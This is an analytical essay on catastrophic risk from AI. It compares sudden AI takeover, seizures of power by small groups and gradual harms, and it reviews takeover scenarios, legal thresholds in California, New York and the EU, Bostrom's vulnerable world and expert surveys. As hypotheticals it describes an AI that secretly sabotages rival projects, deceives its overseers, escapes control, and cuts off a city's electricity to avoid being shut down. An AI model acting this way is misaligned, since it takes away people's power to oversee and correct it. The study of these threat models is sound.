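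Visibility is an unreliable way to tell sudden catastrophes from gradual ones. It works for tanks outside a parliament, which are hard to miss, and for a dying language, whose decline few of its speakers may notice. It fails for HIV, which multiplied among people for around 60 years before doctors first described AIDS in 1981, and for the Aral Sea, which shrank in plain view and left fishing boats stranded. People often see the damage from a gradual harm but underestimate how far it will go.

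The point of no return is clear when someone launches a missile that nobody can recall. Gradual harms can have one too, but people may pass it without knowing. The last passenger pigeon died in a zoo in 1914, but the species was probably doomed years earlier, because it seems to have bred well only in enormous colonies.

This point can come early. Suppose people begin with all the influence over society and lose two percentage points of it each year. Reversing the loss takes ten years and fails if their share falls below 50% before they finish. Their share reaches 50% in year 25, so they have to start by year 15, when they still hold 70% and may see little reason to hurry.

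| Criterion | Runaway technology | Seizure by a small group | Gradual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours to years | Days for most coups, years for some leaders | Usually years or decades |
| Single decisive event | Often, such as an escape or release | Often, but some seizures take many steps | None, unless a shock ends the process |
| Agent that intends the result | Possible but not necessary | Yes | Not necessary |
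| Visibility | May stay hidden until it has spread | Preparations often hidden, takeover usually visible | Damage often visible, its importance often missed |
| Point of no return | When it spreads faster than people can remove it | When opponents can no longer organise | Hard to locate, even afterwards |

Only intention comes close to a clean division, and it separates seizures from the other two categories without separating sudden catastrophes from gradual ones.

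### Seven stories of AI takeover

"Distinguishing AI Takeover Scenarios" (2021), by Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin, compares seven scenarios in which AI systems with undesirable goals end up making the most important decisions about the future. Three variables are enough to tell them apart: whether AI capability jumps suddenly, whether one AI system or many take over, and what goals the systems have.

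Clarke and Martin distinguish two ways for a system to acquire bad goals. In *outer misalignment*, developers train the system towards a badly chosen goal, and it learns that goal. In *inner misalignment*, the system learns a different goal from the one it was trained towards, even if the developers chose well.

| Scenario | Sudden jump in capability | Systems that take over | What they pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
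| Brain in a box | Yes | One | A badly chosen goal or an unintended one |
| Flash economy | Yes | Several | More production and trade |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | No | Many | Targets that are easy to measure |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | No | Many | A world that looks good to human judges |
| Production web | No | Many | More production |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | No | Many | Unintended goals that make influence useful |
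| Soft takeoff | No | One | A badly chosen goal or an unintended one |

"Speed" in this scheme refers to progress in AI, which can be slow even if the takeover is fast. AI improves gradually in both parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In the second part, companies install it throughout the economy, then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off one automation failure after another, and people cannot regain control. In the first part, there is no particular moment at which the loss of control becomes irreversible.

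The systems' goals affect when the point of no return comes. A system that must keep the world looking good to people needs great skill before it can deceive them or seize the sensors and reports they rely on. A system that cares only about production can turn against people as soon as they can't stop it. Clarke and Martin therefore expect the point of no return to come sooner when the goals are further from what people want. They also expect more accidents beforehand in that case, which might serve as warnings.

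In a follow-up essay, Martin points out that fast and slow scenarios depend on different assumptions. A fast scenario requires AI that can overpower the rest of the world soon after its release, starting from almost nothing. A slow one requires people to keep using dangerous AI for years, usually because companies or countries are competing. The fast scenarios are less likely if no machine could outwit everyone at once, and the slow ones are less likely if governments would act after the first serious accidents.

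The scheme covers only AI with undesirable goals of its own, so it leaves out a president whose AI army obeys every order. It also leaves out much else. In a survey of AI safety and governance researchers that Clarke and Martin cite, the median respondent thought that "brain in a box" and the two parts of Christiano's essay together covered only half of the possible existential catastrophes from AI.

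### Catastrophe by many separate paths

Critics often say that specific stories of AI catastrophe have too many details to be likely. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, agrees that this is a fair criticism of any single story. In the usual story, a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and conquers the world. Sotala argues that the danger does not depend on this story, because catastrophe could happen in any of several ways.

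An AI system might be able to cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent if it were skilled enough at manipulating people, hacking or biological warfare. It might not need to escape, because its owners could release it. They might do so to make money, to commit crimes, because they thought it deserved freedom, because they trusted it, or because they were dying and had nothing to lose. It could also make all the decisions while remaining an adviser in name, because its advice had always been right and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

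An AI system could cause a catastrophe without a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala uses "major strategic advantage" to mean enough power to cause a global catastrophe, with ten million deaths or more, whether or not the system could then rule the world. A system might attack even if it would probably fail. Suppose its chance of success is 10% now and would be 30% in a year, but there is an 80% chance that a rival AI system will act first and ruin its plans. Waiting would cut its overall chance to 6%, so it does better to attack now.

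If four independent paths each have a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 19%. Adding paths raises the overall probability, whereas each additional premise in the earlier argument about an AI escape lowered it.

But the paths are unlikely to be independent. Suppose all four require AI that would turn against people, and the chance that anyone builds such AI is 20%. If each path then has a 25% chance of leading to catastrophe once such AI exists, its overall chance is still 5%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to about 14%. Adding more paths could never raise it above 20%. Sotala's argument therefore answers the complaint about details well, but it is weak against someone who doubts a premise that all the paths share.

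Several of his scenarios are also partly sudden and partly gradual. In one, Google follows the advice of an AI strategist and becomes too powerful for society to stop. The strategist's code secretly sabotages other companies' AI projects, and Google becomes the dominant power in the world. The scenario combines a company's commercial growth, a small group's rise to power and an AI system's hidden influence over that group.

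### Four hard cases

An elected leader can seize power gradually by removing the checks on it, as Alexander Lukashenko did in Belarus over ten years. He won a free presidential election in 1994. A referendum in 1995 let him dissolve parliament, and another in 1996 greatly extended his powers, after which he replaced the parliament with a loyal one. A third, in 2004, abolished the two-term limit. The process was slow and public, but it was a seizure because he sought the power and escaped the checks on it. The events of 1996 came close to a self-coup in the middle of this gradual process.

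A leader with no such plan would be harder to classify. He might weaken a court one year to save a popular law, and take over a television station another year to win an election. After ten years, he could hold unchecked power he never set out to acquire.

People might willingly give power to an AI system that later misuses it. Suppose a government lets an AI system run the power grid, then the tax office and finally the police, because it does each job better than people did. Ten years later, the system cuts off a city's electricity to stop people from shutting it down. This scenario combines a gradual, voluntary handover with sudden, hostile misuse.

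The two kinds of catastrophe differ in whether people could still have taken the power back the day before the attack. If they could, the attack decided the outcome, and the case is close to an AI system escaping control. If they could not, they had already lost control during the handover and only noticed because of the attack. They would have been just as powerless if the system had continued to behave well.

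A company could come to own most of an economy by lawful trade. Suppose it produces 1% of a country's output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. Its share reaches 9% after ten years, 25% after 15 years and 52% after 20. More than half of the increase comes in the last five years, so a process that began slowly may seem sudden to people who notice it late.

A company that grows dominant by selling to willing customers without breaking the law has concentrated power rather than seized it, as long as the state can still tax it or break it up. Around 1880, Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil, and its methods included secret discounts from railways. The Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911, and the company obeyed. If a future company could ignore such an order, the order and the refusal might be the decisive event that was missing from its years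 of trading.

Slow institutional decay can make a sudden coup easy. In July 1932, the German chancellor Franz von Papen used an emergency decree to remove the government of Prussia, the country's largest state, and take over its police. A general strike had helped defeat Kapp's coup in 1920, but by 1932 more than five million Germans were unemployed, and union leaders did not call a strike because they expected it to fail. Chancellors had also been governing largely by emergency decree for two years, so one more decree was less shocking.

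A state's decay can matter even when a coup against it looks sudden. If decay raises the chance that a coup attempt succeeds from 10% to 50%, then on average five out of ten attempts succeed instead of one. Four of those five would have failed without the decay, even though each successful coup still has its own plotters and its own decisive day.

### Distinct kinds or a continuum

The argument that sudden and gradual catastrophes differ in kind is based on their causes. A runaway requires something that copies or improves itself, and a seizure requires people who take power. Gradual harm requires only many separate choices, each of which may be sensible for the person who makes it. On this view, the two kinds can occur together and still be distinct, just as pneumonia and heart failure are different diseases even when a patient has both. They also need different responses, since police can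 arrest people who plot to seize power but have nobody to arrest when thousands of companies replace their staff with AI.

Those who see a continuum can reply that one kind of catastrophe can turn into another without a clear break. *Paths to failure*, by O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues, charts AI scenarios by how independently AI acts and how far a single actor dominates. It places today's world low on both scales. If many AI systems become independent, society may lose control in the way Christiano described. If one company or state uses AI to dominate the rest, the result may be a dictatorship. If one independent AI system dominates, humans may go extinct.

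A dictatorship's position on this chart may change. As the AI became more capable, the rulers would rely on its decisions more and more, until they were figureheads. O'Connell and colleagues call this "takeover from within". It could turn a seizure of power into an AI takeover so gradually that the change would have no specific date.

They also predict that all these futures will tend to end with a single, misaligned AI system in charge. That prediction depends heavily on their opening assumptions that sufficiently advanced AI will probably be uncontrollable and that developers will probably not know by then how to give it good goals. Takeover from within is plausible without these assumptions, since people can come to rely too heavily on an adviser they could still dismiss.

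Both sides are partly right, because "runaway" and "seizure" describe who or what gains power, while "gradual" describes how the change happens. Lukashenko's rule was therefore both a seizure of power and a gradual change. Speed, visibility and the difficulty of reversal all vary by degree, so there is no natural line between sudden and gradual. Whether somebody deliberately took power is closer to a yes-or-no question, although the leader without a plan is a borderline case.

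### Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers need a line even if there is no natural one, because companies must know which dangers to assess and report. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's database of AI laws, shows how California has drawn it. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

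It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
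- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Large developers must publish how they assess and limit such risks, including those from models they use only internally. All frontier developers must report serious incidents. Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe is ten million deaths, about 200,000 times California's.

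New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but lawmakers have already amended it. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, the version the governor signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The amended version, signed in March 2026, dropped the prohibition and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. The bill text from the New York State Senate specifies that a fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

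The EU AI Act's *Article 3*, by contrast, defines a "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the European market, and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

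| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Single incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Required |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Not required |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Required |
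| EU AI Act and code of practice | No figure | No figure | Not required |

California's earlier wording, which MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes, was broader because it covered a "course of conduct". Suppose an AI system acting alone steals $2,000 from each of 600,000 people over a year, or $1.2 billion in total. The thefts are clearly a course of conduct, but the enacted law does not define "incident", so a court could treat them as 600,000 incidents, each far too small to count.

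In principle, all of these laws cover a runaway AI system. The California and New York laws mention a model that evades control, and the European code lists loss of control as one of four risks for companies to assess. But the American laws are better at making companies plan for a disaster than at making them report a near miss. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or billion-dollar damage from the Hugging Face break-in, so it would count as a "critical safety incident" in California only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

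None of them would cover gray goo or a mirror bacterium that people made without advanced AI. Even if a frontier model helped create a mirror bacterium, California's weapons clause might not apply to scientists who did not intend to make a weapon.

The American laws would not cover most seizures of power. A bloodless coup might injure nobody and destroy nothing. If a president ordered AI-controlled drones to kill 200 protesters, the deaths would exceed the threshold, but the AI would be under human supervision and would not have evaded anyone's control. Both laws also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so a president who changed the law first might be exempt. The laws could apply to a military AI system that was secretly loyal to its maker, because it would evade the control of its user, the army. The risk would still have to involve enough deaths, injuries or damage.

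European law comes closer to covering seizures of power. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* lists harm to democratic processes among the possible systemic risks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* mentions concentration of power, but only as an example for companies to consider when they draw up their own lists of risks. The four risks they must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The AI Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would be the most useful ones in a coup.

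The American laws require a single incident, which excludes nearly all gradual harm. Under the European code, speed, chain reactions and irreversibility contribute to a systemic risk but are not essential, so a slow risk can qualify. The risk must still be specific to the most advanced models. If people lost their influence because millions of businesses used ordinary AI, perhaps no single developer would have a systemic risk to report.

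There are good reasons to require an incident. A company can estimate whether its model could help someone make a weapon, but it cannot easily estimate its share of the blame for a weaker democracy. Officials can also confirm an explosion more easily than a loss of influence. Competition, employment and election laws may be better suited to gradual harms. California could restore the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" without giving up these advantages. The law would then cover the theft from 600,000 people, but still not a loss of influence that killed nobody and destroyed no property.

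## How preventing one danger affects the other

Since the mid-1980s, only two institutes, one American and one Russian, have officially held the smallpox virus. That leaves fewer places from which the virus could escape. But everyone else has to trust two governments not to use it, and the Soviet government secretly produced smallpox as a weapon. If every country had kept samples, no government would have had this advantage, but an accident would have been far more likely.

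AI companies face a similar choice when they decide whether to publish a model's weights. If a company keeps them private, it can monitor how people use the model and withdraw it if necessary, but its leaders decide who benefits. Publishing them prevents a monopoly, but the company can't recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards by training the model further.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers about AI that does AI research. The researchers' most frequent concerns were concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. Some also explained why particular remedies might be worse than the problem.

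### The urn of inventions

The best-known argument for tight control is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

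Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments might ban nuclear physics or confiscate glass and batteries, but the secret would get out and some of the materials would remain. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

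Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

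Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, which today would be over 1.2 billion, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | How devastation happens | Example | Main remedy |
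|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People use a technology without realising how dangerous it is | A physics experiment destroys the planet | Caution by everyone who could use it |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that somebody will choose it | Nuclear bombs made from glass and batteries | Preventive policing |
| 2a | Powerful states gain from destructive acts | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Global governance |
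| 2b | Many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Much worse global warming | Global governance, sometimes with policing |

In Bostrom's typology, gray goo released by accident could be a Type 0 disaster, and gray goo released by a terrorist would be Type 1. The seizure of power by a small group has no type of its own. A world dictatorship that killed few people and left output intact would not count as devastation. Bostrom's paper discusses dictatorship as a possible downside of the remedies.

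### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom first considers milder remedies. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, but people could slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls "differential technological development". He sees little hope in changing people's motives. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, the world contains more than 8,000 such people. Halving their number might reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because some weapons would need only one willing user.

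He concludes that general protection against Type 1 dangers would require police to stop almost everyone who prepares an attack. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around their neck with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. If this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world output.

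Policing by states would not restrain the states themselves, so Bostrom adds a global authority strong enough to prevent wars between great powers and to make every state police its own territory.

He acknowledges that these institutions could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not weigh these risks against the benefits. He also writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose safeguards on everyone else would suffice. His argument therefore supports rule by a sufficiently careful conqueror as much as it supports a democratic federation.

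Waiting until a black ball appears to build a surveillance system could be too late, because the system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery might spread within days. Bostrom suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits this might make oppression more likely, since a later ruler would only have to switch it on.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Oppressive surveillance could increase the number of people who want to destroy the system.

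Bostrom's low threshold for devastation, the death of 15% of people, also weakens the case for the remedies. Humanity could probably recover from such a disaster, as Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a larger share of its population. A world dictatorship with near-perfect surveillance might be permanent, so someone could reasonably accept some risk of a recoverable disaster to avoid a smaller risk of permanent tyranny.

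### Four policies for AI

**One central project.** In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be "the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI". Its members would ban such work everywhere else. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a national programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

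Davidson and colleagues noted that a single project would be under less pressure to rush, but that nobody outside it could check its work. An international board could divide control among many governments, but the country hosting the computers might seize them.

In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that no existing institution could build AGI without inviting an attack, because the AI would threaten everyone if it escaped control and would still threaten its controllers' rivals if it didn't. He thinks careful development under an agreement among many parties could go well but isn't possible under present conditions.

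*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a standoff in which the threat of "preventive sabotage by rivals" deters any state from seeking dominance in AI. The paper also proposes keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, much as governments guard uranium.

Deterrence is meant to stop one country from dominating the others, so it does little to prevent a coup within a country. If a president used AI to sideline the courts, foreign governments might see no threat to themselves. Sabotage could also escalate. Aguirre expects attacks on training runs or chip factories to continue until the countries involved can no longer race or no longer attack, and he thinks either outcome would probably mean a catastrophic war.

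In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for distributing technology widely while building better defences. He calls this position "d/acc", where "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wants faster progress on technologies that help people protect themselves without a central authority, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. In polls he ran on social media, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in highly advanced AI to a monopoly by any single group. His followers are not a representative sample, but the result suggests that some technology enthusiasts fear a monopoly more than a delay.

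This policy works only if defence can keep up with attack. An attacker needs to release a deadly virus only once, while defenders have to protect billions of people. Aguirre also doubts that good AI could contain dangerous AI that anyone can download. He thinks people would have to give the good AI so much authority that they would lose control to it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a negotiated slowdown in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Insider.gr (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he was also open to slowing down.

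A slowdown would give researchers more time to make AI safe, and would also shrink the leader's advantage. A company with a six-month lead has AI about 2.8 times as capable as its rivals' if AI capability doubles every four months, but only about 1.4 times as capable if it doubles every year.

The difficulty with a slowdown is getting everyone to join. A company or country that stayed out could take the lead, so a partial slowdown might put less careful developers in charge. An agreement among today's leading companies might also protect them from newcomers. Inspectors could check large data centres without watching everybody, which would make a slowdown far less intrusive than Bostrom's Panopticon. That would change if better methods let people train dangerous AI on a few ordinary computers.

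### Measures that might reduce both dangers

Some safeguards seem to avoid the conflict between central control and wide distribution. Davidson has argued that many measures against AI-enabled coups would also help prevent AI takeover. For example, an auditor looking for hidden goals may find one whether a chief executive planted it or it arose by accident.

A chief executive who planted a hidden objective in an AI system would try to obstruct an audit that might find it, while one who did not know about the objective would want the auditor to succeed. A company's own auditors could therefore help prevent a runaway, but only auditors the chief executive could not dismiss would be much use against a planned seizure of power. A government that feared a coup by an AI company might appoint its own allies as auditors and acquire the power it was supposed to limit. Auditors who answered to several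 independent institutions would be harder for one group to control.

Shared access reduces the danger of a seizure of power more clearly than that of runaway technology, because every additional user might misuse the AI or give it too much freedom. A company could limit this risk by letting others use a model on its servers without giving them the weights, but the company could cut them off in a crisis.

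Security measures that make a model harder for spies to steal can also make it harder for the model to copy itself to outside computers. But they can make a leader's access to the model more exclusive. They protect against a seizure of power only if they restrict the leader too, for example by requiring several people to approve any change to the model.

Buterin suggested a more ambitious form of joint control in January 2025. Large AI computers would need signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running, and the bodies could not approve one machine without approving all the others. In an emergency, they could slow AI development everywhere by withholding their signatures. They could stop AI but not direct it, so they could not easily use it to rule. The plan would fail if a country built chips that did not need the signatures. A faction with influence over even one body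 could also threaten to stop everyone's machines.

### How each danger can cause the other

Fear of one danger can lead people to accept a greater risk of the other. Bostrom imagines that the leaders of the Manhattan Project had found a 1% chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. He thinks they might have gone ahead anyway, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. An AI company that expects a rival to misuse powerful AI has a similar reason to cut its safety tests short.

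A small group could also cause a runaway by using AI to seize power. The leader of a coup could not easily ask people to check the AI, since most of them would oppose the coup. He would have to rely on the AI's own reports, or on other AI systems that might share its hidden goals. The AI might leave him in office as long as other people would take orders from him.

Human rulers have made this mistake with soldiers. In the 1240s, the Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub built up a guard of slave soldiers because he trusted them more than other troops. The guard was loyal to him, but that loyalty did not pass to his son and heir, whom they murdered six months after al-Salih died in 1249. Slave soldiers and their successors ruled Egypt until 1517.

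Making AI more obedient reduces the danger of AI takeover, but it also gives anyone who wants to seize power a better tool. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a powerful AI will obey the people in charge of it. If it doesn't obey, it has a 20% chance of taking over. If it obeys, they have a 10% chance of using it to seize power. The overall chances are then 10% for an AI takeover and 5% for a seizure of power by people.

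Suppose better training raises the chance of obedience to 90%. The chance of AI takeover falls to 2%, but the chance of a seizure of power rises to 9%. The total falls from 15% to 11%, so the training is an improvement if the two outcomes are equally bad. With these invented numbers, it would do more harm than good only if a seizure of power were more than twice as bad as AI takeover.

AI that pursued good values of its own might refuse to help with a coup, but people might then be unable to correct it if those values turned out to be wrong. Anthropic's constitution is meant to avoid both problems. Under it, Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but may not deceive or sabotage the people who legitimately oversee it to avoid correction or shutdown. People could then still stop the AI but couldn't make it do whatever they liked, although retraining could still remove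 the refusals.

### Rule by a few people or by AI

In a 2025 essay, Davidson argued that rule by a small group might be even worse than AI takeover. Someone willing to seize the world by force is likely to be unusually ruthless, while developers train AI to be considerate and may partly succeed. But an AI that took over would have shown that its training had failed in at least one important way.

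Human rulers would probably keep some people alive and value some of the same things as their subjects, such as friendship or art, while an AI system with alien goals might value none of these things. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) that the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. If he is right about what AI takeover would mean, most human dictatorships would be better. But a cruel ruler with permanent power could keep people alive in misery, which some would consider worse than extinction.

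A mild dictatorship might seem worth having if it prevented AI takeover. Suppose the dictatorship would destroy a tenth of the future's value and AI takeover would destroy all of it. If AI takeover otherwise had a 20% chance of happening, a dictatorship that was certain to prevent it would halve the expected loss, from 20% to 10% of the future's value.

This calculation assumes that the dictatorship would prevent AI takeover. But a coup carried out by AI can leave a person in charge only if the AI hands over the power it has won, and AI that does so is less likely to have been a threat. Suppose AI is obedient in 80 of 100 possible futures. If someone staged an AI-enabled coup in all 100, the result would be 80 dictatorships and 20 AI takeovers. Without coups, people might stop the disobedient AI in ten of the other 20 futures, which would leave ten AI takeovers and no dictatorships. The coups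 would therefore have made both outcomes more common.

The reply is weaker if the danger comes from more advanced AI that nobody has built yet, because a dictator might stop its development, while competing companies would not. Even so, few people who support a dictatorship for this reason would end up ruling it, and the rest could not make the dictator keep his promises.

### What experts estimate

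The largest surveys on the subject come from AI Impacts, a research project that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

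The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, while some researchers' very high answers raised the mean to 18.3%. In the 2023 survey, the median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

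These answers do not represent all AI experts. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, and the survey probably included too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at these venues. The question is also ambiguous, because respondents could disagree about whether rule by a few people counts as "disempowerment of the human species".

Wording can change the answers a great deal. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents about the same outcome when caused by people's inability to control AI. The median rose to 10%, even though AI could also cause the outcome in other ways. In 2024, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance was 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

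Other surveys concern narrower events. In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked about several causes of human extinction, including nanotechnology. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, estimated the chance of extinction from AI. Toby Ord gave his own estimate for AI in *The Precipice*.

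Several AI researchers have given personal estimates more recently. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, gave his. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports the estimate that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, gave to the BBC. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites estimates by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

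| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey | Extinction from nanotechnology weapons | By 2100 | 5% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey | Extinction from a nanotechnology accident | By 2100 | 0.5% |
| Tournament, experts on AI | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals | 100 years from 2020 | 10% |
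| Hubinger | Extinction from AI | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Hinton | Extinction from AI | Ten years | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Irving | Human extinction | Not specified | About 50% |
| Williams, as reported | Human extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

None of these figures comes from counting past cases, because no such catastrophe has happened. Hinton himself said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. In the Scripps News article, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that scientific claims must be testable, much as Bareis and colleagues did. A prediction of extinction can be proved wrong only if it has a deadline, such as three years.

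There are far fewer estimates for a seizure of power. Caplan's 5% estimate for a lasting totalitarian world government covers all causes, not just AI, over a thousand years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative that included "power centralisation" among 24 risks from AI. The study's 272 experts put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 above 10%, even with cost-effective precautions. But the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so power could become concentrated enough to qualify without a coup.

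Adding such figures together would be a mistake. The MIT experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of more than 10%, so the sum would exceed 180%. With exactly a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one of the 18 happening would be about 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always happened together. The same catastrophe could also fall into several categories. For example, a cyberattack that let a small group take power would involve weapons, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation.

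The probabilities of AI takeover and seizure of power cannot simply be added, because both can happen. Suppose each has a 10% chance, including a 4% chance that a group seizes power with AI and later loses control of the AI. The chance of at least one is then 16%, not 20%. Hubinger's and Caplan's figures cannot be combined this way because they cover different periods and nobody has estimated how likely both events are to happen.
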